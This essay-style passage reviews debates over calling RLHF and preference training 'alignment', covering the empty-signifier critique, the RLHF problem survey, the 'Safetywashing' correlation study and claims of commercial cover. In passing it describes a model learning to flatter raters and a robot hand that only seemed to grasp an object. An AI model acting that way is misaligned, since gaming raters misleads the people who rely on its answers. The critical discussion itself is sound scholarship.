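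In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that people can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. They found that writers used "alignment" to mean conforming to people's wants, intentions, standards or expectations, and also to mean preventing far-future catastrophe. Hardly anyone objects to alignment in general, but people who collect training data have to be specific about what they want. OpenAI's summarisation team, for example, asked contractors to choose the best summary and gave them detailed criteria for a good one. Kirk and colleagues wanted developers to state openly which behaviour they wanted and who had defined it.

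Since then, "alignment" has become a common technical name for preference training and some supervised training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that in language processing the term used to refer to matching words between sentences in different languages, such as Chinese and English. The book uses it for bringing a model's outputs into line with human expectations. It distinguishes "instruction alignment", done by supervised fine-tuning, from "human preference alignment". FeedME, a supervised method, would count as alignment under this definition. Someone who knows only that a company has "aligned" its model therefore can't tell whether it used RLHF.

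*Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses "alignment" for the effect of preference training on a small Llama model. The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They then copied internal activity from the "aligned" model into the base model, which made the base model's behaviour fit human preferences better. The result is evidence about where preference training acts inside a network, but not about whether the model would behave well in situations that the comparisons didn't cover.

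*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats alignment as matching a model to preference data. It describes PPO, DPO and a newer relative of PPO as methods that adjust how strongly a model favours one answer over another until this matches the recorded preferences. If raters consistently chose flattery, a model that learned to flatter them would be well aligned in this sense. Christiano would call that a failure of alignment, at least where users wanted the truth.

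Some researchers have responded by splitting "alignment" into narrower terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts RLHF under "preference alignment", which means meeting users' expectations. It reserves "value alignment" for agreement with broad human ethics and "safety alignment" for firm limits, such as refusing malicious requests. These distinctions make it easier to say that a company has done one kind of alignment without the others. But the same passage describes the reward model in RLHF as approximating human values, so some of the older ambiguity remains.

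### What critics said about the method and its tests

Casper and colleagues published their survey of RLHF's problems in July 2023, when companies were already using RLHF in their main chatbots. They criticized the method but introduced it as a technique for training AI systems "to align with human goals". They distinguished problems that better RLHF could solve from fundamental ones that would need a different approach. They classed the case of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object as solvable, because the problem was that people couldn't see enough of the scene.

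One of the fundamental problems was that people can't reliably judge difficult work, which OpenAI's alignment team had admitted in August 2022. In one study the survey cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues concluded that RLHF was not a complete framework for safe AI and asked companies to disclose more about how they used it. The critics and developers therefore disagreed less about the method than later arguments over the label might suggest.

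Ren, Basart and colleagues addressed the label more directly in *Safetywashing* (2024), their term for presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. They suspected that common safety tests made this easy, because a more capable model would score better on them anyway.

To check, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Each model's position on it became its capabilities score:

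capabilities score = sum of (standardised test score × weight of that test)

They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 90% if five models are in the same order on both lists except for one swap between neighbours, and near zero if the orders are unrelated. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. To measure alignment, they used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades 80 conversations, and Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between two anonymous models.

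| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and capabilities score | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench and computing used in training | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena and capabilities score | 62.1% |
| Chatbot Arena and computing used in training | 61.5% |
| Tests of general ability with one another, on average | 67.5% |

By these figures, the alignment tests correlated with general ability about as strongly as tests of general ability correlate with one another. A company could therefore raise its alignment scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that both tests were highly liable to be used for safetywashing.

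This study is good evidence about the tests but weaker evidence about RLHF. All 26 models had been fine-tuned as assistants, and they differed greatly in size, so the study mostly shows that people prefer the answers of stronger models. It doesn't isolate what preference training adds to a given model. People don't always prefer the larger model, since labellers preferred InstructGPT's smallest version to the full GPT-3.

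Ren and colleagues also described an argument that alignment had become "business alignment" because researchers had reduced human values to preferences, and then to preferences about commercial tasks such as summarising and editing copy. This argument fits InstructGPT's training data rather well. But they listed it among intuitive arguments for and against alignment research that they called dubious, and they relied on the correlations instead. Their study helps explain why someone looking at published scores would find it hard to tell safety work from ordinary improvement, but it can't show why OpenAI paid for RLHF.

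### Was the safety language a cover?

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen argued that Dario Amodei, Christiano and others had used RLHF to make GPT models safe in superficial ways, which made them easier to sell. Ellen said the researchers were in effect safetywashing, because they implied that they could make the models safe while also scaling them up. Ellen thought people worried about AI were less inclined to oppose this work because they trusted the researchers, and might have opposed the same work by developers with no interest in safety.

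The "alignment" label plausibly shaped how outsiders saw RLHF. People who worried about AI encouraged engineers to join the RLHF researchers at Anthropic, and some invested in the company. But they had known several of the researchers for years and had other reasons to trust them. Ellen warned that the essay was not a balanced analysis and allowed that RLHF might have enabled interesting work on more complex alignment proposals. Ellen also expected that any company first to market would have had to make similar fixes to satisfy customers and regulators. If so, the work had a commercial use regardless of what it was called, but that doesn't show that the researchers' safety reasons were insincere.

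Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, accepted that human feedback had improved language models but called RLHF "deeply insufficient" for safety. They objected that developers had let crowdworkers decide what words like "harmless" meant, though crowdworkers judge isolated examples and can't see the harm a system does once it is part of an institution. They also cited experiments in which raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were short or ungrammatical. Drawing on Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents in complex systems, they argued that a general-purpose model is hard to make safe because nobody can specify everything it should and shouldn't do.

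Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argued that stories about value alignment affect how people see language models, and so how much money and political support the technology gets. They offered this as a reason to study such stories and didn't measure the effect. They wrote that companies and researchers often claim RLHF makes models conform to human values. That criticism is fair for much of the publicity, but it fits OpenAI's InstructGPT paper poorly, because Ouyang and colleagues had said whose preferences the model followed and distinguished these from human values.

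Christiano shared some of the critics' worry. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he told researchers to reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. In a much later footnote, he wrote that people overestimate how differently systems trained with RLHF behave from systems trained in other ways, and that they misunderstand RLHF "in all kinds of wild directions".

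Others counted the spread of RLHF as a success for safety research. One forum commenter said people had despaired ten years earlier of writing human values into a formula, and called it progress that everyone now expected the big AI companies to use something like RLHF by default. OpenAI's alignment researchers had wanted other developers to adopt their methods, and on this view a label that made RLHF attractive to industry was useful. The argument depends on whether companies that adopt RLHF go on to work on the problems it can't solve, or treat alignment as solved.

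Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano warned of another risk in the label. If companies used alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, people annoyed by those chatbots might turn against alignment altogether. Casper quoted this warning and agreed with it in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*.

### OpenAI's label or ChatGPT's success?

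OpenAI's use of the word "alignment" clearly influenced some early accounts. Kahn put "The Alignment Problem" in his headline on the first day. The Princeton class listed FLAN and LaMDA under misalignment 16 days before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have been the reason. But the instructors took their definition from Anthropic, and a class about OpenAI's paper would naturally follow the paper's framing. One newsletter and one class are also too little evidence of what most journalists or researchers thought.

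ChatGPT seems to explain the size of the audience for alignment better than InstructGPT does. Kirk and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that alignment had attracted unprecedented attention over the previous year from policymakers and ordinary citizens as well as researchers. Most of those people had probably never read about InstructGPT. Most likely, OpenAI and Anthropic led specialists to associate "alignment" with training assistants, and ChatGPT then made many more people want to read about that training. This is partly a guess, because it rests on a handful of documents.

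The share of preference-training papers that use the word "alignment" would be better evidence of ChatGPT's influence on the term than the total number. Suppose that 10 of 40 papers used the word in the ten months before ChatGPT, and 400 of 1,600 did so the year after. The total would have grown 40-fold, but the share would still be 25%, so ChatGPT would have made the subject popular without changing what researchers called it. If the share had instead risen from 25% to 60% between January and November 2022, ChatGPT couldn't be the cause, because the rise came before its release. The next step would be to check whether those papers cited OpenAI or Anthropic for the term.

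An experiment could test whether the word "alignment" changed anyone's opinion of RLHF, which counts of papers wouldn't show. Researchers could give two groups of readers the same description of InstructGPT's training, calling it "alignment" for one group and "preference training" for the other, and ask both how much it would help control a system more capable than its makers. If the answers were the same, the label probably mattered less than its critics believe. A large difference would show that the word can mislead people, though not that OpenAI chose it for that reason.
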